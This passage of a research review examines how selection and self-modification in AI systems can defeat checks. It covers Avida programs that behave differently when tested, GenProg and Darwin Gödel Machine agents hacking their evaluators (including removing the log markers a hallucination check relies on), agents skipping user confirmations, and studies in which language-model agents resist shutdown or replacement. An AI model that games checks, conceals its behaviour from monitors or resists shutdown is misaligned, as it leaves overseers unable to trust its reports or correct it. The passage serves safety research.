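He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs that programs met in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The programs now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. Only new mutations triggered a test, so a program that passed could keep making exact copies of itself without being tested again. If the task doubled its speed, it would copy about one and a half times as fast as an ordinary program, on average. A program that always performed the task would fail its first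 test, so the check now favoured programs that performed it only some of the time.

More testing would have reduced the problem without removing it. Suppose the system had tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that was fast even once. A program that performed the task half the time would pass only about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performed it one time in twenty would still pass about 60% of the time and keep an average advantage of 5%. Repeated testing would make the unwanted behaviour rarer, but even a small advantage compounds.

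Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have outcopied its ancestors. He was now measuring copying rate, which determined a program's success, in the environment where the programs competed. Occasional bursts of speed and gains spread over several generations both counted against a program. But he had unusual advantages, because he cared about a single number, could read it for every program, and could delete any program immediately. Developers have no such number to read during a program's normal operation that would show whether it will resist being stopped.

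The programs' behaviour counts as self-preservation because it prevented their deletion. It is also harder to oversee than the behaviour of the scheduler that lost its safety check through a lucky edit. Anyone who looked for the scheduler's daily check would notice it was missing, but the Avida programs behaved as required whenever the test measured them.

### Programs that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it. A user writes tests that a correct program should pass, and variants that pass more of them leave more offspring. The researchers control all the copying, so this is breeding rather than open competition.

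In one project the fitness function rewarded programs for producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files. With the files missing, the scoring code gave a perfect score to that program and all the others.

Selection explains this less well than it explains the Avida case. The deletion helped every program equally, so the program responsible gained no advantage. A single destructive edit was enough, because the program could write to files the evaluator relied on. After that, the scores no longer distinguished good variants from bad ones, so selection could not repair anything until someone noticed.

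Another project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which kept them within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. The repaired version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In all these cases the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

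### How much the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories of surprising results on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, and the researchers who gave them became co-authors. But nobody counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often a check fails. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

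The collection could also be falsely reassuring, because it includes only tricks that somebody discovered. Ofria noticed the trick in his experiment because he could see copying rates in the whole population as well as the test results, and the two disagreed. An experimenter with only the test results would have concluded that the check was working.

Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight bias makes these failures look more predictable than they were. The outcome seems obvious once someone explains that the test inputs never changed. Randomising the inputs did not solve Ofria's problem, but sometimes one correction is enough. In another of the stories, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the food and reversed their last response. Randomising the order solved that problem.

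One well-understood case is enough to show that a program can behave differently during a test without understanding the test. It is weak evidence of how quickly the same thing would happen in a large program edited by a language model. A language model makes far fewer useless changes than random mutation does. It might therefore produce this behaviour sooner, or it might avoid the behaviour because the code would resemble a mistake.

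### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet a version of the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble older ones because developers copy and adapt what worked, and some spread more widely than others. Selection usually favours organisms that spread at the expense of others. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where favours are returned, and Hendrycks expected neither kinship nor reciprocity to protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are.

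By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. In one of his examples, one AI system is easy to switch off, while another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be costly. The second is more likely to still be running later and to serve as a model for its successors. He did not expect developers to prevent this by choosing less selfish systems, because competition between companies and between armies would force them to choose whatever performed best.

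In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who decides which variants reproduce, so they cover dogs as well as wolves. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people usually kill a dog that attacks them or at least prevent it from breeding. Natural selection in this broad sense has therefore produced the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts from the broad sense but draws his conclusion from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which variants reproduce.

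They call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it regains that control. By this standard AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Mostly, people want systems that are helpful and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich do not think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since it has far more uses and nobody fully understands how it works, but they point out that breeders shaped animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to be aggressive and an army could do the same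 with AI systems.

Boudry and Friederich are right that the criterion matters more than the fact of selection, but their comparison with dog breeding works best when the breeder can see the trait in question. In *Hyperagents*, nobody looks at each version before it becomes a parent. The system chooses parents by a fixed rule, as in GenProg, and such a rule can favour a version that everyone who set up the system would have rejected, like the scheduler without its safety check.

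### Selection for appearing useful

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that because people select AI systems for being useful, the more likely fault is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. However, being useful is hard to distinguish from seeming useful, and people who rate a system reward both.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each one's descendants receive. That allocation is the system's fitness. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of two parts:

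f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, a perfectly capable and honest system has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceptive one has 13. Harris proves that average fitness in the population approaches the highest total that can be reached. In this example it can approach 13 only if capability and deception both approach their maximum.

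The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that each system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps its fitness and from then on produces only copies of itself. Without such assumptions, fitness need not rise at all, since capable systems could keep designing worse successors. Under Harris's conditions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so any deception they carry persists. The model also treats capability and deception as independent. If evaluators caught most deceptive systems and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness and the result would no longer apply.

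Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the pressure to deceive people in particular, though he accepts that systems could still exploit the tests. Avida shows that this risk is serious, because its check was entirely automatic and still favoured programs that behaved differently when tested.

### What Avida says about the dispute

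Hendrycks can cite Avida as a case where selection produced self-preserving behaviour without any intention, despite the experimenter's efforts. Ofria was selecting against fast copying, and for a while the only fast copiers that survived were those his test could not detect.

The case also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies to the objection that an AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection may be circular. They add that deception produced by natural selection would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The Avida programs were not hiding an existing motive. The difference between their test and population behaviour arose from mutation, then spread because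 the check removed competing programs.

Avida supports Boudry and Friederich in another respect. The programs copied themselves, and Ofria could only reject some of them. Faster copying remained an advantage because he let the programs that passed his check compete freely. If he had chosen every parent by a score unrelated to copying speed, there would have been no selection pressure to get past the test. GenProg worked more like that, and although its programs defeated their evaluators, nothing in the accounts suggests that they came to resist deletion. Ofria also won in the end, which fits their view that an attentive breeder can respond.

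Avida therefore supports a narrower claim than Hendrycks's. If a behaviour helps a program multiply, and a check removes only the cases it detects, selection will favour the cases it misses. This claim does not concern power-seeking, and it applies to a breeding programme only where the breeder's score rewards the behaviour the check is meant to prevent.

A model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) helps show why detection matters. In the model, people reduce the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. Being aligned reduces a system's offspring by a share c, and the penalty reduces a self-directed system's offspring by a share π. If people judge perfectly, selection favours alignment whenever π is greater than c, so with c at 10%, any penalty above 10% is enough. Mistakes raise that threshold to about 22% if people catch only half of the self-directed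 systems and wrongly penalise 5% of the aligned ones. If they catch none, no penalty is large enough. In Avida, the system deleted every program that failed the test, which is the heaviest possible penalty, but programs that stopped copying on the test inputs never failed.

### How close AI is to open competition

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder settings, where people choose what reproduces, from ecosystem settings, where whatever happens to spread succeeds. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their argument that imperfect attempts to control an evolving AI system will select for the ability to evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. He agrees that this would happen if AI systems ever reproduced without supervision, which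 he thinks they probably will at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe.

Müller and his co-authors disagree with Boudry about whether current methods are already moving towards such a setting. They place the Darwin Gödel Machine close to it, while Boudry considers the machine an example of breeding because people set its benchmarks. Müller and his co-authors also argue that farm animals are a poor comparison. Breeders chose animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect how well people can control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a weak comparison for a program that edits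 its own code, since they can act only on the board.

Müller and his co-authors also note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that many people with different tastes can still act as breeders, as they did with medieval crops, and that their variety makes it less likely that all systems will become selfish. But if all the breeders rewarded cheap and uninterrupted operation, their other differences in taste would not remove that shared pressure.

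Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. Ofria's experience suggests measuring how fast each lineage spreads in actual use, separately from the test that decides which versions stay.

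## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code and tests each change on programming tasks, without the prior proof that the original Gödel machine required. Müller and Boudry classify this system differently.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. That first agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Each iteration has four steps:

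1. The selection rule, which is much like the one in *Hyperagents*, draws a parent from the archive. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and its log from a benchmark task, and writes a request for one new feature.
3. The parent builds that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The evaluator gives the new agent 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get a further 140 tasks, for a more precise score.

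Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

The first agent solved 20% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the useful edits were ones a programmer might make. For example, the agent gave itself a way to replace one passage in a file instead of the whole file, and it began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

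The prompt for the second step, reprinted in Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents*, includes the benchmark's private tests and the parent's results on them. The instruction is to improve general coding ability, and the system relies partly on this wording to keep the answers out of the next version. The gains seem mostly real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, and it improved further when the researchers gave it a newer language model.

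Two comparison runs show which parts of the design matter. When the first agent wrote all the changes, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the system had no archive and always built on its latest version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. But an archive that never discards a working version also keeps any unsafe ones, and new versions can still be built from them.

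The researchers ran the experiments inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a time limit on each run. They monitored the agents' changes to their own code and found no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments.

### The version that removed the markers

When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log it reported six passing tests that it had never run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the joint project, such false logs then became part of the agent's context, and the agent continued as if its code had passed the tests.

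Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system fix its tendency to invent tool calls. They ran it for 150 iterations and tested each version on only three programming tasks, because they expected a version that invented tool calls in one task to do so in others. Under a new score, a version earned one point per task if its log contained no invented tool calls, and a second if it also used tools in all its calls to the model.

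To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A check then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call.

The best version that did not cheat averaged 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried ways of stopping the invented calls, such as deleting them from the output when no tool had run. Another version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. It still invented tool calls, but the check could not detect them without the markers.

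This is a clear case of objective hacking. The program changed the evidence that the check relied on. It did not change the check itself, which the researchers had hidden from it and which lay outside the code it could edit. The GenProg program that deleted its target files had defeated its evaluator in much the same way.

Two modifications leave little room for the gradual selection seen in Avida. The language model wrote the decisive edit in one step, and it is hard to tell why. A comment in the new code, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like ordinary tidying. But Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the program could read the checking code, though they give no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. A programmer who was only tidying would presumably remove the markers about as often either way, so some of the edits were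 probably responses to the check.

Sakana AI reports that the cheating was easy to catch because the archive records every change. A person had to catch it, since the selection rule would have treated the cheating version as the best in the archive. People can read 150 changes by hand, but they could easily miss one that looks like routine cleanup. With many thousands of versions, they would need a way to choose which changes to read.

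### Which parts of the loop should stay fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its archive or the rule that selects parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed mainly to save computing power, since letting the system evolve them might require exponentially more. They also suggest, as a safety measure, including a part that the program can never modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Later systems, however, can modify more of the self-improvement process.

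| System | What the program may edit | What stays fixed | What this means for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and way of working | The language model, the step that requests new features, the selection rule and the tests | Developers can trace each change, but the program can alter the logs that a check uses |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | All of that, and the whole modifier | The language model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and the selection rule | Developers must also watch how the program's method of changing itself develops |
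| Hyperagents, side experiment | The selection rule as well | The language model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of rounds | The newest version influences which lineages continue |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task solvers, the modifier and the evaluators | The scoring and control code, and the labelled examples that evaluators must match | Developers depend on how well the examples cover what the program produces |

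In *Hyperagents*, letting programs rewrite the code that modifies them had benefits. Without being told to, programs built a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a tool for tracking scores. One program had come to accept 99% of the conference papers it judged, so it was right only 49% of the time. A bias detector it had added to its own code flagged this, and its accuracy rose to 63% after a correction.

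These ways of improving also carried over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had evolved to judge papers and design rewards for robots, and had them grade answers to mathematical olympiad problems. When they transferred only the modifier, the best new grader it produced gained 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 within 50 rounds, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the task solver. A modifier that had learned to get around checks might also keep doing so on a new task, though the researchers did not test for this. If so, developers would have a reason to test a modifier separately before using it on a new task.

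The case for letting programs write the selection rule is weaker. In the side experiment, some of the formulas that programs wrote increased exploration when progress slowed, but they did not beat the researchers' handwritten rule. Developers who let a program write this rule would therefore give up some control without any demonstrated gain.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go furthest by letting the loop improve its own evaluators. They do this because some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark that can score the result, and programs can learn to exploit the benchmarks that do exist.

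The system divides the search into periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator grades all the task solvers while the system develops candidate evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on these examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares scores from different evaluators.

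This standard limits how much worse an evaluator can get. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the labelled examples, and suppose the system's estimate of each Q is off by at most η. Iacob and colleagues prove that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If η is 3 percentage points, the system may rate the old evaluator 3 points too low and the new one 3 points too high, so the replacement can be at most 6 points worse. Ten such replacements could in principle lose 60 points. But the 6-point limit applies to every evaluator in the comparison, so developers can cap the total loss at 6 points by always including the first evaluator. They can also remove the error by testing every candidate on all the examples.

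Without the labelled examples, an editable evaluator could make the loop behave like a hedonistic agent, which judges success by whatever goal it has at the time. The examples prevent this only while the program cannot change them, and only for work that resembles them. A reviewer might match human judgments of human-written papers but be too lenient on AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues found this in a comparison system whose evaluators were fixed during the search. Its reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones.

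To correct the bias, they collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and gave the next reviewers credit for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. This remedy is blunt because it also rewards reviewers for rejecting any AI-written papers that deserved acceptance.

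On new tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, the co-evolved system's coder passed 82.1%, while the comparison system's passed 75.0%. The co-evolved system's progress at writing papers is harder to judge, because no human reviewers read the papers and the AI reviewers disagreed. The average acceptance rate among four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but one accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5%.

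In the programming run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the code reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one edit can improve both. Sharing code is also a risk for oversight, because one faulty edit could make the coder introduce an error and the reviewer miss it.

The simplest protection against a trick like removing the markers is to keep both the evidence and the evaluator out of the program's reach. If the sandbox had recorded which tools ran, the program could have changed its own logs without affecting the score. But developers must still be able to change the evaluator, because tests can go out of date.

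### Whether safe behaviour survives improvement

A program can get better at its task without cheating and still become less safe. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution". In their study, a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it could consult its notes on past work. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABENCH* that such comparisons do not show whether a particular failure came from the agent's changes to itself or from chance.

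The SEABench benchmark pairs each self-improving agent with a copy that cannot change itself. The agents are personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, finances and health records. Each self-improving agent can rewrite one part of its setup, either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The model's weights stay fixed. Each of the 48 task sequences has five ordinary tasks, during which the agent can change itself, followed by five safety tests, during which it cannot. The agent is never asked to become less safe, and every safety test can be completed safely.

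Das and colleagues tested three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Self-improvement raised the agents' completion rate on safety-test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their unchanged copies failed none.

That contrast greatly overstates how often self-improvement causes harm. The researchers selected tests that the unchanged copy passed, then revised them to find ones that the self-improving agent would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests from this search, the self-improving agents failed 32% and the unchanged copies failed 24%. Only the self-improving agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged copy failed in 242. Chance does not easily explain the remaining gap, but because the candidates came from a search for failures, neither percentage estimates the failure rate in everyday use.

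The failures often began with a change that had been useful. An agent that had gathered details from several sources for one task might make this a rule for every later task, including one where the recipient should not see such details. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. Agents also treated a demand for speed or completeness as permission to skip a confirmation. Changes to tools led to failures most often, in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to standing instructions and 37% for changes to memory.

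As a remedy, the researchers built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. In tests on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the failures that came from instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. An agent's reasoning can be harmless even when it then calls a faulty tool. Developers who rely on such a monitor would also need to inspect the tools.

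A program's behaviour can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them more efficient. One natural optimization is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test until the service introduces delegated permission, which lets someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing the token. The edited program then keeps acting without permission, while the original remains safe because it checks every time.

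The researchers introduced changes of this kind partway through the process, along with new tests that could detect the problem. In one experiment, they combined their tasks with selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and another evolutionary system. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program through the hundredth round because it still ranked programs by their old scores, though each time the archive already contained a correct program.

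Updating the scores solved most of the problem. At the end of a 60-round comparison, 22 programs were unsafe with the old scores and none with the updated ones. On a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways, 25 were unsafe with the old scores and 3 with the updated ones. The three remaining failures show that even up-to-date scores can miss problems that the tests behind them don't cover.

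Which programs the system rechecks also matters. When Yunbei Zhang and colleagues required only the parent of the next version to pass the new tests, 22 of 72 runs still ended with an unsafe program in use. When they required the program in use to pass, no run ended that way on the main tests, even if the parent was unsafe. A developer with little time for testing should therefore test the running program first.

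A system that detects a failure also needs a safe program to fall back on. Many loops keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed them too. In one experiment, two models were each given 42 faulty programs to repair. In 14 of these 84 cases, both of the model's proposals failed, and the usual rule left the faulty program running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

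Rolling back is also risky, because an old version may have passed only the old tests. The researchers therefore rechecked each old version before using it, and paused the program if none passed. In their core study, which followed programs for 12 generations, both this method and full testing of every new version ended with entirely correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if a program is used only briefly.

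Repairs also worked better when they started from the original version of a program. Six rounds of editing the current version left 14 of 42 faulty programs unsafe, while editing the original version of the same programs left only one. The advantage varied considerably between models, and stronger models repaired most programs from either starting point. Developers who kept only the latest version would lose the option of starting from the original.

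*SAHOO* describes a system meant to limit drift during self-improvement. A small model, Qwen3-8B, went through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. The system measures drift with an index that combines changes in meaning, in the statistical pattern of the output, in structure and in vocabulary, with the most weight on meaning. It stops when the index passes a set limit, when a cycle breaks all its safety constraints, or when earlier gains seem likely to disappear.

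Scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, with no constraint violations. On questions that test truthfulness, scores rose by only 3.8%, and there were 170 violations over 63 tasks, more than half of them fabrications. Average drift on these questions was well below the limit, so low drift did not guarantee truthful answers.

The main results compare the three kinds of task with each other rather than with runs that lacked the safeguards, so they don't show how much the safeguards helped. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%, which makes its claims about stability hard to rely on. Because the cycles ran separately for each task, the experiment is weaker than SEABench at testing how improvement on one task affects behaviour on the next.

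### Telling self-preservation from other faults

A job scheduler that rewrites its own code could develop three different faults. If it counts jobs as finished when it has only opened them, it is hacking its objective. If it stops asking permission before it deletes old files, it has lost caution. If it skips the daily pause in which developers inspect it, that counts as self-preservation, because it has removed a restriction on itself. A single edit can cause more than one of these faults, but developers would test for each differently.

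The version that removed the markers was hacking its objective. Its high score made it more likely to be used as the basis for new versions, but did not affect whether it was kept, because the archive keeps every working version regardless of score. Removing the markers did weaken oversight, since the developers could no longer use the check to detect when the agent was inventing its results.

SEABench mostly found that agents became less cautious. The failures closest to self-preservation were those in which an agent stopped asking for confirmation, since this removed a person's chance to refuse. But the agents skipped confirmation to finish a user's task, and nobody was trying to stop or replace them.

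In the permission experiments, the rule for choosing what to run kept faulty programs in use for dozens of rounds after tests had exposed them. This could easily be mistaken for self-preservation, but the programs did nothing to cause it. When the researchers changed only the rule, the faulty programs went out of use.

None of these experiments shows whether a self-improving program would avoid a pause or a rollback if it could. In the permission experiments, an outside controller decided when to pause a program or restore an old one. In the systems that evolve agents, the programs cannot edit the code that runs the search. Even in the *Hyperagents* side experiment, the newest version could choose parents but not add rounds. The absence of resistance is therefore weak evidence of what such programs would do with more control.

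A direct test would place the pause routine in the editable code and run the loop under two evaluators, one that counts the time lost to pauses and one that ignores it. If versions without the routine spread only under the first evaluator, selection for speed would be the likely cause. If the routine disappeared equally often under both, the language model would be removing it for some other reason, perhaps only to tidy the code. Telling the model plainly to keep the routine would help separate these cases, although the program that removed the markers had received a similar instruction.

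## Tests of whether language-model agents accept shutdown and replacement

Researchers can test self-preservation more directly in language-model agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or email. They give the agent a task, let it learn that someone will stop or replace it, and record what it does. The agent's code and weights stay the same during these tests, and no selection rule chooses among variants, so they test only the planning route to self-preservation. SEABench let agents change themselves, but nobody tried to stop them.

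The results still matter for self-improving programs, because systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that surrounds a language model but leave the model itself unchanged. If that model tends to resist being stopped, every version of the program starts with that tendency.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the study, each model used a command to request the next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

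In those runs the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept the shutdown. Adding such an instruction reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction. An agent that aimed only to solve problems would have resisted regardless of the wording, so these models evidently gave some weight to instructions too.

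In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test with a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if its very next action was the request that triggered the shutdown. Without any instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs, though many of its other actions were fairly innocent, such as trying to submit its answers early. With a warning and an instruction to comply, it complied in 84% of runs. In the other 16%, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing the task or at least saving its progress.

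The researchers then told the model that the shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and that it should stop by making the next request. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when they said they would wipe it and install a newer model. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run. Even under the original instructions, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

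Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. It also tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its test and found them less effective than the ones it had written. The team concluded that behaviour in this setting depends too much on wording to show whether a model has a mild preference for staying on.

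The puzzle-like setting also makes the results harder to interpret. Without a prior warning, Gemini considered whether the notice was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. With the warning, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89%. A model that takes the notice for an obstacle in a puzzle may be trying to do what the researchers seem to want.

In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that a model that accepts shutdown under better instructions may still see it as an obstacle to its task but give more weight to obeying. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning, about one task and one obstacle, and gave no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic replied that instrumental convergence consists of this kind of reasoning repeated across many tasks.

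The critic seems to be right about the definition, since Bostrom's thesis requires only that staying in operation help with an agent's goal, whatever that goal is. But the experiment counts against the idea that these models value their survival as a final goal, because they gave it up whenever the instructions were clear enough. The remaining dispute is whether training on longer tasks will strengthen the instrumental reasoning until instructions no longer outweigh it.

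Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He objects to using this as evidence that future systems would resist even when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested only one task, and it involved no serious harm. With clearer instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Google DeepMind's instructions eliminated the resistance in the models it tested.

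His point about harm still holds, because we can't infer what a model would do in a catastrophe from the fact that it keeps solving maths problems. His point about relying on a single task is weaker now, because two studies from autumn 2026 cover far more situations.

### Requests to stop ordinary coding work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) use recordings of agents at work instead of building a special scenario. They cut a recording off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They tested seven models on 150 programming tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten sampled cutting points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

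A request to stop could also be an attack, such as an instruction that someone has hidden in a file for an agent to read. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agents check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from their operator.

With this check available, agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on repairs to public software, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' conversations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

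Without the signature check, the rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some of the increase was probably sensible caution. In another experiment, the researchers hid requests to stop in data that the agents read while working. An agent should ignore such requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A model can therefore look safe in a shutdown test because it will stop for anyone, including an attacker.

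Distrust does not explain every failure. On the developers' conversations, 61% of failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, though these were under 1% of all tests on those conversations. In about a quarter of all failures there, the agent said that the task came first. Some agents wanted to submit work that was nearly finished. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took a budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to work faster.

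Biyani and colleagues tested how agents respond to a request, but not whether they would try to prevent the request from being made. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score, although it would not be corrigible in Carey and Everitt's sense. All the goals in the tests came from the recorded tasks, so the results also don't show how an agent would act on a goal it had acquired in training.

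### Decisions an agent makes about itself

In November 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a broader test in *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands the agent a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, and learns from its tools that the report will lead to its removal. The person leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent. The researchers judged self-preservation by what the agent did, whatever its reason.

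A language model rated each agent's resistance from 0 for complying promptly to 3 for refusing or preventing the outcome the person needed. Any rating above 0 counted as self-preservation. Fixed rules separately checked the record of tool calls to see whether the needed step had happened. On held-out episodes, the model's agreement with human labels on whether self-preservation occurred was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

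Agents built on 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the needed step never happened. The self-preservation rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The average is a poor guide to everyday use because the scenarios are deliberately hard. In the 46 basic scenarios, eight conditions encourage self-preservation. For example, the agent faces permanent deletion, nobody will review what it does, and the work will probably fail without it. The other 96 scenarios relax just one of these conditions.

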